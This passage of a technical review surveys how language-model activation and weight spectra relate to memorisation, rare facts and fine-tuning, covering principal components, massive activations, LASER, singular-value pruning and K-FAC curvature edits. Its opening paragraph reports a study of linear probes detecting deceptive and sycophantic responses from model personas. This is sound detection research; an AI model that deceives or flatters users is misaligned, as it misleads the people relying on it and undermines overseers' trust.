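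Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, applied the method to deception, using eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant. PC1 separated the honest from the deceptive personas, which is not very surprising because the two groups were chosen to be opposed. PC1 could also pick out deceptive responses, to some extent, in five data sets that were not used to construct it, which is more informative. The same was true of sycophancy. Classifiers trained on the top three components also transferred better between most pairs of data sets than classifiers trained on the full activations, though some did worse on the data set they were trained on. The experiments covered only models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

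### How the spectrum changes during training

Directions such as the one for truth take time to develop. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a linear direction.

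Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the whole spectrum through the training of the OLMo and Pythia models. They summarised it by its effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th component, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. For the matrix diag(100, 1, 1) it is 1.12, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

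While training loss fell steadily, the effective rank dropped at the very start of training, grew two- to threefold, then fell again as variance concentrated along the leading directions. Li and colleagues measured memorisation across these phases as the rank correlation between a Pythia model's probabilities and those of a simple statistical model that looks up the longest matching string in the training data. Memorisation rose while the effective rank was growing, peaked near the end of that growth, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the growth and the later fall in effective rank. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, most of the improvement came during the later fall.

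Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and any two things that change late in training will appear to go together. The findings therefore don't establish that broad spectra store memorised strings and concentrated ones store general knowledge. Li and colleagues also offer a mechanism, based on a small linear model trained with the usual loss. Each singular value of the model's features grew in proportion to its current size, so strong directions attracted more of the new information. The late contraction appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions. This makes the feedback loop that Bernas and colleagues proposed more plausible, but doesn't show that it operates in a full transformer.

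The spectrum keeps changing after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example responses and during training on human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than it had before if given 16 attempts at each, but fewer if given 256. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model explored a narrower range of solutions.

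### Keeping the top directions or removing them

Researchers can test whether a model depends on its leading components in two ways. They can keep only those components, which tests whether they are sufficient, or remove only those components, which tests whether they are necessary. The two tests can give very different results.

Li and colleagues tested both keeping only the top directions and removing them in six Pythia and OLMo-2 models on SciQ, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. The unmodified models scored between 84% and 97%. Keeping only the top 10 directions reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, and keeping only the top 50 reduced it to between 31% and 33%. Removing the top 10 or the top 50 never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. The removal results suggest that the weaker directions were enough for this task without the top 50, which is a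 narrower finding than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model needs the full spectrum. SciQ is also a lenient test, since anything a direction adds equally to all four answers cancels out.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar experiment on GPT-2, but with only the first kind of intervention. The experiment projects the residual stream at blocks 3 to 8 onto the leading components and measures perplexity on Wikipedia text.

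| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

The numbers show that the top directions are not sufficient, so compressing a model by keeping most of the variance is risky. We can't tell from them how important the top directions are, because the numbers would be much the same whether those directions were useless or essential.

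Massive activations probably account for much of the result. PC1 dominates in GPT-2 because of the first token of each passage, so the eight directions that hold 95% of the variance likely describe mainly that token. The other 5% may include most of what distinguishes the remaining tokens from one another. Normalisation makes the damage worse, because the projection removes most of an ordinary token's vector and the next block scales up what is left to the usual length. The block therefore receives an input unlike those it was trained on.

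Salfati explains the result with a formula:

importance(d) = variance(d) × sensitivity(d)

To estimate sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each direction, equal to 1% of the activation's length, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Sensitivity was roughly the same for all 768 directions, and Salfati infers that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity is a constant s, the formula makes importance s × variance(d), which is exactly as concentrated as the variance. Eight directions with 95% of the variance would have 95% of the importance, and keeping only those eight should do little harm. It does great harm, so either the formula or the estimate of uniform sensitivity must be wrong for this case.

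The formula is reasonable for small changes. Suppose someone replaces the coefficient along d with its mean, and the loss has the same slope and the same curvature h along d at every token. The slope terms then average to zero, and the expected rise in loss is

½ h × variance(d)

Variance times a sensitivity measures importance if the sensitivity is a curvature and the deviations are small. Massive activations deviate too much for this to apply. After normalisation, a token with a value of 3,000 is almost the same as one with 2,970 but very different from one with zero, so the effect of adding 1% noise does not predict the effect of removing the value.

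Some evidence also suggests that sensitivity is not uniform across directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured an MLP's gain, or how much it amplifies or shrinks the component of its input, along each of about 1,000 directions. Gain was higher along directions with more variance, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 among the principal axes. Components along random directions shrank the most in the later blocks. These measurements describe the response of a single MLP, not the effect on the model's final prediction.

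Salfati's other argument is that in Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance at block 15 overlapped only 4% with the 128 that best predicted the output of the last block. For comparison, two random subspaces of this size in 4,096 dimensions share about 3% of their squared length. But Salfati found the predictive directions with canonical correlation analysis, which is designed to disregard variance and rescales the data so that all directions have nearly equal variance. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence about whether high-variance directions matter. The study is also small, with two models and, in most experiments, 16 evaluation samples.

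Delisle and Tan ran the missing removal test at the middle layer of eight models, setting every token's PC1 coefficient either to the mean over all tokens or to the mean over tokens at the same position in the text. The table gives the loss for five of the models. An increase of 0.7 in loss doubles the perplexity.

| Model | Unchanged | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
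| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |

All five models depend on PC1. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, replacing a token's PC1 coefficient with a value that depends only on the token's position makes almost no difference to the loss, so these models barely depend on any other information about the text in that coefficient. The replacement works less well in Pythia and Qwen, probably because some of their massive activations occur at positions that vary from text to text. The importance of PC2 is hard to predict from its rank. Removing it hurt GPT-2 about 30 times as much as removing a random direction, made no difference to Qwen, and slightly improved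 Gemma.

PC1 also contains little information about what a model is about to predict. Delisle and Tan used linear predictors to estimate how uncertain each model was about the next token. PC1 alone accounted for 2% to 6% of the variation in uncertainty, while the rest of the activation accounted for 60% to 78%.

The layers soon after the massive activations form seem to depend on PC1 the most. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of a single early MLP in Llama, which raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the correct PC1 coefficient at the middle layer only lowered it to 10.82, so the layers in between must already have produced wrong outputs. In GPT-2, the same kind of removal did no harm.

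These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who removed 50 directions from Pythia-1.4B with almost no loss in performance, but the two studies probably removed different directions. Li and colleagues computed theirs from the last token of each text, where massive activations are rare, and mostly studied the last layer, where the first component is much weaker. A model's top components can therefore be essential or dispensable, depending on the tokens and layer used to compute them.

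### Equal use with unequal variance

In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance which features the network computes, so it is hard to say whether variance reflects their importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs, most of them irrelevant, to report two things through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, A. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others is odd:

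easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one perfectly and got both right on new inputs. The two features had the same role in the last hidden layer, since each determined one output, but the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no trace of the hard feature.

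A network can do this because the next layer's weights can make up for a difference in scale. Suppose the easy feature sets its coordinate to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1. Their variances are 9 and 1. If the output weights are 1 and 3, both outputs are 3 or −3, and the network is equally confident about each feature. If sensitivity is the squared weight, then in Salfati's terms the hard feature has a ninth of the variance and nine times the sensitivity.

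Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network relies on both directions. Pushing the activations along the easy direction flipped the easy answer for every input without changing the hard answer, and pushing along the hard direction did the reverse. The hard answer took a much smaller push to flip. They also repeated the two interventions from the previous section on a smaller scale. With only the top two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Dropping the top components instead preserved the hard feature better.

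Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and features it learns early tend to keep more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest comes from the network being able to compute a hard feature in several ways, using different intermediate steps that spread the feature's variance over several directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned all of them perfectly. This result is the most relevant to stored knowledge, since most facts are rare in training text.

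The bias is common but not universal. Lampinen and colleagues also found it in transformers, where features that came earlier in the model's output tended to have more variance too. But in one set of image experiments, networks with residual connections gave more variance to shape than to colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave slightly more variance to the hard feature.

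Any method that ranks directions by variance has this bias. Adding more easy features to the network pushed the hard one into later and later components, so no fixed number of components is sure to include it. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Ignoring variance altogether doesn't solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, so most of the weak directions there are irrelevant.

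*Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on one data set and then on another, and found that a linear classifier could tell from the activations which data set a test item belonged to. The two groups overlapped completely on a plot of PC1 and PC2. The first ten components together accounted for less than 30% of the variance, and the signal lay among the lower-variance directions. A classifier can read this signal, but that does not establish whether the model uses it.

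### From a component to a claim about the model

Even a component that matters need not correspond to a single feature, because principal components must be orthogonal and features need not be. Take two independent features, each with variance 1, along unit vectors f₁ and f₂ whose cosine is 0.8. PC1 points along f₁ + f₂ and has variance 1.8, while PC2 points along f₁ − f₂ and has variance 0.2. PC1 holds 90% of the variance but matches neither feature, and removing it takes away 90% of the squared length of each feature vector. If the features are orthogonal and equally strong, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so the choice of components is arbitrary. Liu and colleagues encountered near-ties in variance, so they compared whole subspaces between layers.

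To show that a direction drives a behaviour, researchers need to add it, remove it, and compare the results with those for a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for a direction linked to derailed responses in an 80-layer model. Adding the direction produced the behaviour. Removing it at every layer reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the items used for fitting and testing were swapped. Removing a random direction left 19 derailed responses in the first test and 23 in the second. The direction clearly contributes, but it is probably not the only cause, since some responses still derailed without it. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a large push along one feature can hide the effects of others and make that feature look like the only mechanism.

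For changes to the weights, a dominant direction does support one firm conclusion. Suppose an update to a matrix has the form ΔW = guᵀ, where u is a unit vector. It changes the output for an activation a by g(u·a), and the average squared size of that change over the sample is

|g|² uᵀCu

The energy along u therefore determines how much the update changes the matrix's output on average. This is true whatever u represents, as long as C is computed from the activations the matrix actually receives.

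A coordinate's second moment is an average, so it does not show how many tokens an update along that coordinate would affect. A coordinate that equals 10 at every token has a second moment of 100, and so does one that equals 100 at 1% of tokens and zero at the rest. An update along the first changes the layer's output at every token, while an update along the second changes it at only 1% of them. Whether that smaller set of changes does any harm depends on what later layers do with those tokens.

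## Where a weight matrix holds rare facts and where it holds shared skills

How much an update changes a layer's output depends on the energy of the activations along its input direction. The same is true of the weights a model already has. If vₖ is the k-th input direction in the SVD of a weight matrix, and σₖ is its singular value, that direction contributes

σₖ² vₖᵀCvₖ

to the average energy of the matrix's output. A strong direction in the matrix has little effect if activations rarely point along it, and a weak one can have a large effect if they often do.

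Researchers have split trained weight matrices into strong and weak pieces in two ways. One ranks the pieces by singular value, which can be computed from the matrix alone. The other ranks them by loss curvature, the second-order rate at which the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Measuring curvature requires running text through the model. Researchers usually test either ranking by deleting the lowest-ranked pieces and checking what the model can no longer do.

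### Deleting weak singular directions

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, deleted the weak singular directions of one matrix at a time, with no further training. They tested this method, called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), most thoroughly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They could delete most directions in the attention matrices with little effect. Deletion did harm in the early MLPs but improved the model's answers to factual questions in the late MLPs. The best single edit kept only 1% of the directions in the first MLP matrix of the last layer. It raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue, from 13.3% to 24.1%.

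To measure how rare each fact was, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy improved most on facts that appeared in few documents. If the deleted directions had stored rare facts, we would expect accuracy on those facts to fall.

Sharma and colleagues then kept only the weak directions instead. The model gave either a common word such as "of" or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that the full matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word.

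Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the LASER edit lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. To find out how MLP and attention layers come to learn different things, they trained a two-layer transformer on sequences where the correct next token had appeared earlier, but a fixed noise token replaced it half the time. The second MLP quickly learned to predict the noise token, while attention learned more slowly to find the correct one. Removing that MLP raised the probability of the correct token to about 98%.

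If large models work the same way, their late MLPs supply common continuations, such as "the" after "in", and these compete with an answer that other parts of the model have already retrieved. The edit would then help rare facts most because their signal is the weakest. The deleted directions would also have held something very common.

It also makes the gain in accuracy less impressive. "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is correct English, but a test that accepts only an immediate answer would count it as wrong. GPT-J's perplexity on text like its training data rose slightly after the edit, from 4.8 to 5.0, as expected if the deleted directions were useful for ordinary writing.

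The gains also varied a lot. On CounterFact, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J did not improve on HotPotQA, a set of questions with longer answers. The best layer to edit differed between tasks, so Sharma and colleagues had to search for it each time. Setting the smallest individual weights of late MLP matrices to zero also raised GPT-J's accuracy, so the effect may not depend on singular directions.

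### When small singular values matter

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict LASER. They compared the trained matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Take a large random matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is at least m, whose entries are independent with standard deviation s. Almost all of its singular values lie between

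s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m)

Singular values outside this range are a sign of training. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a small singular value is not evidence of training. But many MLP matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, so their lower limit is a third of the upper one. A singular value close to zero in one of these matrices means that training has weakened that direction.

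Staats and colleagues then compared the singular directions with the principal components of the activations that enter each matrix. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the directions with the largest and smallest singular values each had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with at least one component, which is high for a space of 768 dimensions. The directions in between matched the components much less closely. In Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values aligned with the activations within the first 1,000 training steps, while those with the smallest aligned only much later.

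This comparison uses the best match among all the components, even if that component has little variance, so it shows that training has shaped the weak directions but not that they carry much of the activations' energy. If a weak direction lines up with a dominant component, its small singular value can understate its effect on the output. A coefficient of 100 multiplied by a singular value of 0.1 gives 10, while a coefficient of 1 multiplied by a singular value of 1 gives only 1.

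The researchers confirmed that some weak directions matter by removing a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth always raised perplexity greatly. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths.

Staats and colleagues try to reconcile this with LASER by arguing that weak directions become important mainly through fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned BERT on yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values beforehand made no clear difference to its final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. However, fine-tuning after the removal can repair the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that the weak directions were unimportant to begin with. Fine-tuning also can't explain the damage to the Pythia model, which had not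 been fine-tuned.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different things. LASER edited one carefully chosen matrix and scored short factual answers, while the Pythia experiment edited every matrix of a type and scored how well the model predicted ordinary text. Directions that supply common words help with predicting ordinary text but can interfere with a short answer.

There is less disagreement about the strong directions. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth*, reduced each matrix of Llama 2 7B to its strong directions, found the largest weights in this reduced version, and added a little random noise to the same weights in the original model. Perplexity rose steeply, and the probability of "Spain" after a prompt about Madrid fell to zero. In a version fine-tuned on mathematics, accuracy on arithmetic problems also fell to zero. The same noise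 did little harm when added to weights chosen in other ways. Language, facts and arithmetic therefore all depend on the strong directions, which suggests that these directions are shared. But this kind of test can't show whether facts or arithmetic also need weak directions of their own.

### Measuring curvature with K-FAC

A singular value measures how much a matrix amplifies a direction, but not how often the activations use that direction or whether the loss depends on the output. The curvature of the loss reflects both, but calculating it exactly takes a lot of compute. A 4,000 by 11,000 matrix has 44 million weights, so a table of the curvature between every pair of them would have almost two quadrillion entries.

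K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces this table with two much smaller matrices, which have about 137 million entries between them in this example. (*CrispEdit* (2026) relies on the same saving to edit facts.) The method dates from 2015, when its purpose was to speed up training. It builds on the fact that each token's contribution to the weight gradient is an outer product, gaᵀ. Choose an output direction u and an input direction v, both of length one, and move the weights along uvᵀ. For one token, the slope of the loss in this direction is (u·g)(v·a). The average of its square,

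E[(u·g)²(v·a)²]

serves as a measure of the curvature. For this, one has to compute g with next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not with the tokens that actually follow in the text. The result is then the Fisher information, which *Under the Influence* (2026) explains is equal, for the loss that language models use, to a standard approximation of the true curvature.

K-FAC also assumes that activations and gradients vary independently, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

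E[(u·g)²(v·a)²] ≈ (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

Here A is the second-moment matrix of the activations entering the weight matrix (called C in earlier sections), and G is the second-moment matrix of the output gradients.

Merullo and colleagues turned this into a way of editing a weight matrix W:

1. Run a large sample of text through the model and collect A and G.
2. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. The vⱼ are the uncentred principal components of the activations.
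3. Write W as a sum of pieces cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Give each pair of directions the score λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the pairs with the highest scores until they make up a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others.

Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 100 and 1. The four pairs score 400, 100, 4 and 1. The highest-scoring pair has 79% of the total, so a threshold of 60% keeps only that pair.

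The score does not depend on cᵢⱼ, the amount of the piece in the matrix. This edit therefore ranks pieces by curvature, unlike the SVD, which ranks its pieces by size alone. If the slope of the loss is zero, deleting one piece should raise the loss by roughly ½λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ², so a piece with a low score can still matter if its coefficient is large, and one has to test the effect of deleting it.

The assumption of independence is also a weakness, particularly for rare knowledge. Suppose an input direction is active at only 1% of tokens, with a coefficient of 10. Suppose the gradient along some output direction is also 10 at those same tokens and zero elsewhere. Each has a second moment of 1, so K-FAC gives the pair a score of 1, but the true average is 0.01 × 100 × 100, or 100. Pieces that serve a single rare purpose are likely to behave like this, so K-FAC may rank them much too low. Merullo and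 colleagues used plain K-FAC. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the average for each pair directly, which takes one more pass over the data, as *Under the Influence* notes.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier research linked memorisation to high curvature, so it may seem odd to look for memorised text in directions of low curvature. When a model has memorised an exact sequence, a small change to the relevant weights stops the model from reproducing it, and the loss on that sequence jumps. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. When memorisation sets in, the training images that a model copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't copy, although curvature can't predict how often the model will copy a particular image.

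These findings concern single examples, whereas K-FAC averages over a whole data set. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 sequences, each with the help of its own private direction in the weights. The curvature along a private direction is 500 for the sequence that uses it and zero for the other 999, so the average is 0.5. If all 1,000 sequences also use one shared direction, with a curvature of 5 for each, the average there is 5. The shared direction is therefore ten times sharper than a private one on average, even though it is a hundred times flatter for the sequence that uses the private one.

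The examples that don't use a private direction dilute it in the average. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling out, but strictly nothing cancels, because no example can make a negative contribution to the Fisher information.

Before editing the model, the researchers checked whether memorised text makes more use of the low-scoring directions. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, activations along the bottom half of the directions were 23% stronger on memorised text than on ordinary text, while those along the top tenth were 26% stronger on ordinary text. The model's singular directions did not show this pattern consistently. In the last layer, for example, the strongest ones responded more to memorised text.

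### Removing recitation

For the main experiment, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model had memorized from its training data. Given 64 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly. They used half of the passages to choose the edit's settings and half to test the result. They did not use a separate set of 512 famous historical quotations, which the model had also memorized, to choose the settings. The best edit kept 60% of the total curvature score in two of the three MLP matrices at layers 23, 24 and 25.

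OLMo-2 7B is convenient for this because it is the one in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. In many other models, massive activations with constant values at a few tokens might dominate A and distort the scores, at least in matrices whose inputs are not normalised.

The researchers compared K-FAC with two alternatives. One deletes weak singular directions. The other, BalancedSubnet, is a supervised method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a set of memorised passages and stays low on other text.

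| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |

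All three methods removed most of the recitation of training passages. The quotations are a more informative test because none of the methods had used them. K-FAC and the SVD both did much better on these than BalancedSubnet, which suggests that many memorised texts depend on the same kind of weak direction. The 7B model edited with BalancedSubnet often just repeated the word "measure" when given memorised prompts.

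The case for curvature over singular values is weaker. On the 7B model, the two edits were almost tied, and the SVD edit raised perplexity slightly less. K-FAC had a clear advantage only on the 1B model. Merullo and colleagues mention that deleting singular directions can make a model drop function words, though they saw only two examples of odd text in their samples. This effect would be expected if Chen and colleagues are right about which words the weak directions supply.

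The two methods differ more clearly in an experiment on images. The researchers trained a vision transformer on photographs and gave 10% of them random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising each case. Before any edit, the model gave the random label for 81.6% of these photographs, and each edit cut this to 3.5%. The model gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with K-FAC and to 67.8% with SVD. Removing the memorised labels could only help here, because they were random.

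The edit raised the language model's perplexity by a fifth, which is a lot for a change to six matrices. Some recitation also remained. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of the exact match doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

Merullo and colleagues also needed labelled examples to choose which layers to edit. K-FAC doesn't train on memorised text, but they had to try different layers and measure recitation after each attempt. Their results don't establish that memorised text is stored in layers 23 to 25. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced memorisation through the training of the Pythia models and could remove it by changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers. Recitation probably depends on a chain of steps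 across many layers, and edits in different layers can disrupt it.

### Facts and arithmetic suffer, logic does not

The edit also affected abilities it wasn't meant to remove. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7B model on a range of benchmarks. Its scores were 95–106% of the original on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a text containing the answer, 74–86% on facts it had to recall from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives the accuracy on some of the individual tests.

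| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two TriviaQA rows. The model's score fell 13 percentage points when it had to remember the answers but only 4 when it could read them, so the drop came mostly from losing access to stored facts, and the model could still understand the questions.

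BalancedSubnet damaged facts and arithmetic much less than the K-FAC edit did, so recitation and factual recall are separable to some degree, even if both rely on low-curvature directions. The K-FAC edit suppressed unseen quotations because its effects were broad, which is probably also why it damaged other knowledge.

Accuracy seems to have fallen most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of relation, such as the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band. Accuracy on the most common relations changed by only a few points in either direction, while accuracy on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, fell by as much as 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it was estimated from how clearly an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, represents each relation, rather than from a direct count. The relations also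 differ in ways other than frequency. For example, companies change their chief executives far more often than countries change their largest cities, so the training text may contain contradictory answers about chief executives.

Arithmetic is harder to explain. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%. The edit therefore seems to have damaged calculation rather than the ability to work out what to calculate.

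The model may have memorised sums as facts, in which case arithmetic would depend on weak directions for the same reason that rare facts do. Or it may calculate them with a method that needs precise directions which little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and the answer affects how to interpret the whole spectrum. If narrow but general procedures also rely on low-curvature directions, then low curvature indicates that few inputs use a direction, not that its content is memorised. In the noise experiment on Llama 2, arithmetic needed strong directions as well, and a calculation can fail when any part it relies on is damaged.

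### How a rare fact comes to lie in a weak direction

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of Muon and Adam came up earlier, analyse a model simple enough to show how frequency could turn into strength. It is a single matrix W that stores facts as a linear associative memory. Fact i has a key vector kᵢ, an answer vector oᵢ and a frequency pᵢ in the training data. All the keys are orthogonal to one another and have length one, and so do the answers. The matrix starts at zero, so every answer is equally likely at first. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then gives

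W = η Σᵢ pᵢ(oᵢ − ō)kᵢᵀ

where ō is the average of all the answer vectors. With many facts, ō is very short, and each term is almost exactly one piece of the SVD, with singular value ηpᵢ. If one fact makes up 1% of the training examples and another 0.001%, the first gets a piece 1,000 times as strong.

The imbalance can shrink later in training, because frequent facts produce smaller errors once the model has learned them. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned fact grew and then shrank as the loss fell. Rare facts are therefore weakest when training stops before the model has learned them well, which is likely for the rarest facts in any large corpus.

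Muon evens out the singular values of the update, so rare and frequent facts gain strength at about the same rate, as Wang and colleagues prove in their simple model. With a simplified form of Adam, learning is balanced if the vectors of different facts have no nonzero coordinates in common, but some facts can fall far behind if the vectors overlap.

Muon's advantage over Adam on the rare people in the synthetic biographies is consistent with this. The most common person had 196,608 training questions, while each of the 16,384 rarest had six. Plain gradient descent with momentum learned the rare people even less well than Adam did. Most of Muon's benefit came from the matrices that are thought to store associations. On ordinary web text, a small model reached a loss of 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the MLPs and the attention matrices that carry content between tokens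 gave 3.59, while using it only for the matrices that determine where the model attends gave 3.89.

These results do not show that rare facts lie along weak singular directions in a large trained model. Wang and colleagues measured the spectra of the weights and the accuracy on rare facts separately, and did not locate individual facts within a matrix. The LASER results also give reason for caution, because the weak directions of GPT-J's last MLP seem to have held some of the most common associations in English.

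The link between rarity and low curvature is firmer, because it doesn't depend on the optimiser. In the simple model, the second-moment matrix of the inputs is

A = Σᵢ pᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ

so the eigenvalue along each key is the frequency of its fact. Muon can make the piece for a rare fact as strong as any other, but the data will still use it rarely, and the input side of its K-FAC score will still be low. If the same holds in real models, deleting weak singular directions should no longer single out rare facts in a model trained with Muon, while the K-FAC edit should still do so. That would be a useful experiment, because it would separate two properties that tend to go together in models trained with Adam.

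But real keys are not orthogonal, and the keys for facts of the same form, such as the capitals of different countries, can overlap heavily. A rare fact of a common form would then have a large component along directions it shares with many other facts, and a small component of its own. The shared component has high curvature because many inputs use it, so only the small component would lie among the weak directions. Deleting those directions could leave a model that still outputs a city when asked for a capital, but the wrong city.

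## How concentrated supervised fine-tuning updates are

To change what a model knows, people usually train it further on examples of what they want, which adds an update ΔW to each weight matrix. If this fine-tuning acted along only a few directions, an editor could check which other inputs use them. Researchers have described fine-tuning updates both as low-rank and as nearly full-rank, partly because they have three different claims in mind:

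- A low-rank update can be enough to teach a model a task.
- Ordinary training, with no limit on rank, finds a low-rank update.
- The strongest directions of an update carry most of its effect.

Evidence that a low-rank solution exists does not establish that training finds it. Separate evidence is also needed to show that the directions in which an update is largest matter to the result, because they may contribute little.

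### Intrinsic dimension and LoRA

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked why a model with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a task from a few thousand examples. They wrote all the pretrained weights as one long vector θ₀. Then they trained only a short vector z of d numbers and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

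where P is a fixed random projection. The smallest d that reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning was their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension. RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, needed about 200 numbers to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers, and so did later checkpoints of the same pretraining run. The 90% threshold is lenient, though. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the short vector has to reach only 76.5%, and guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question already gives 50%.

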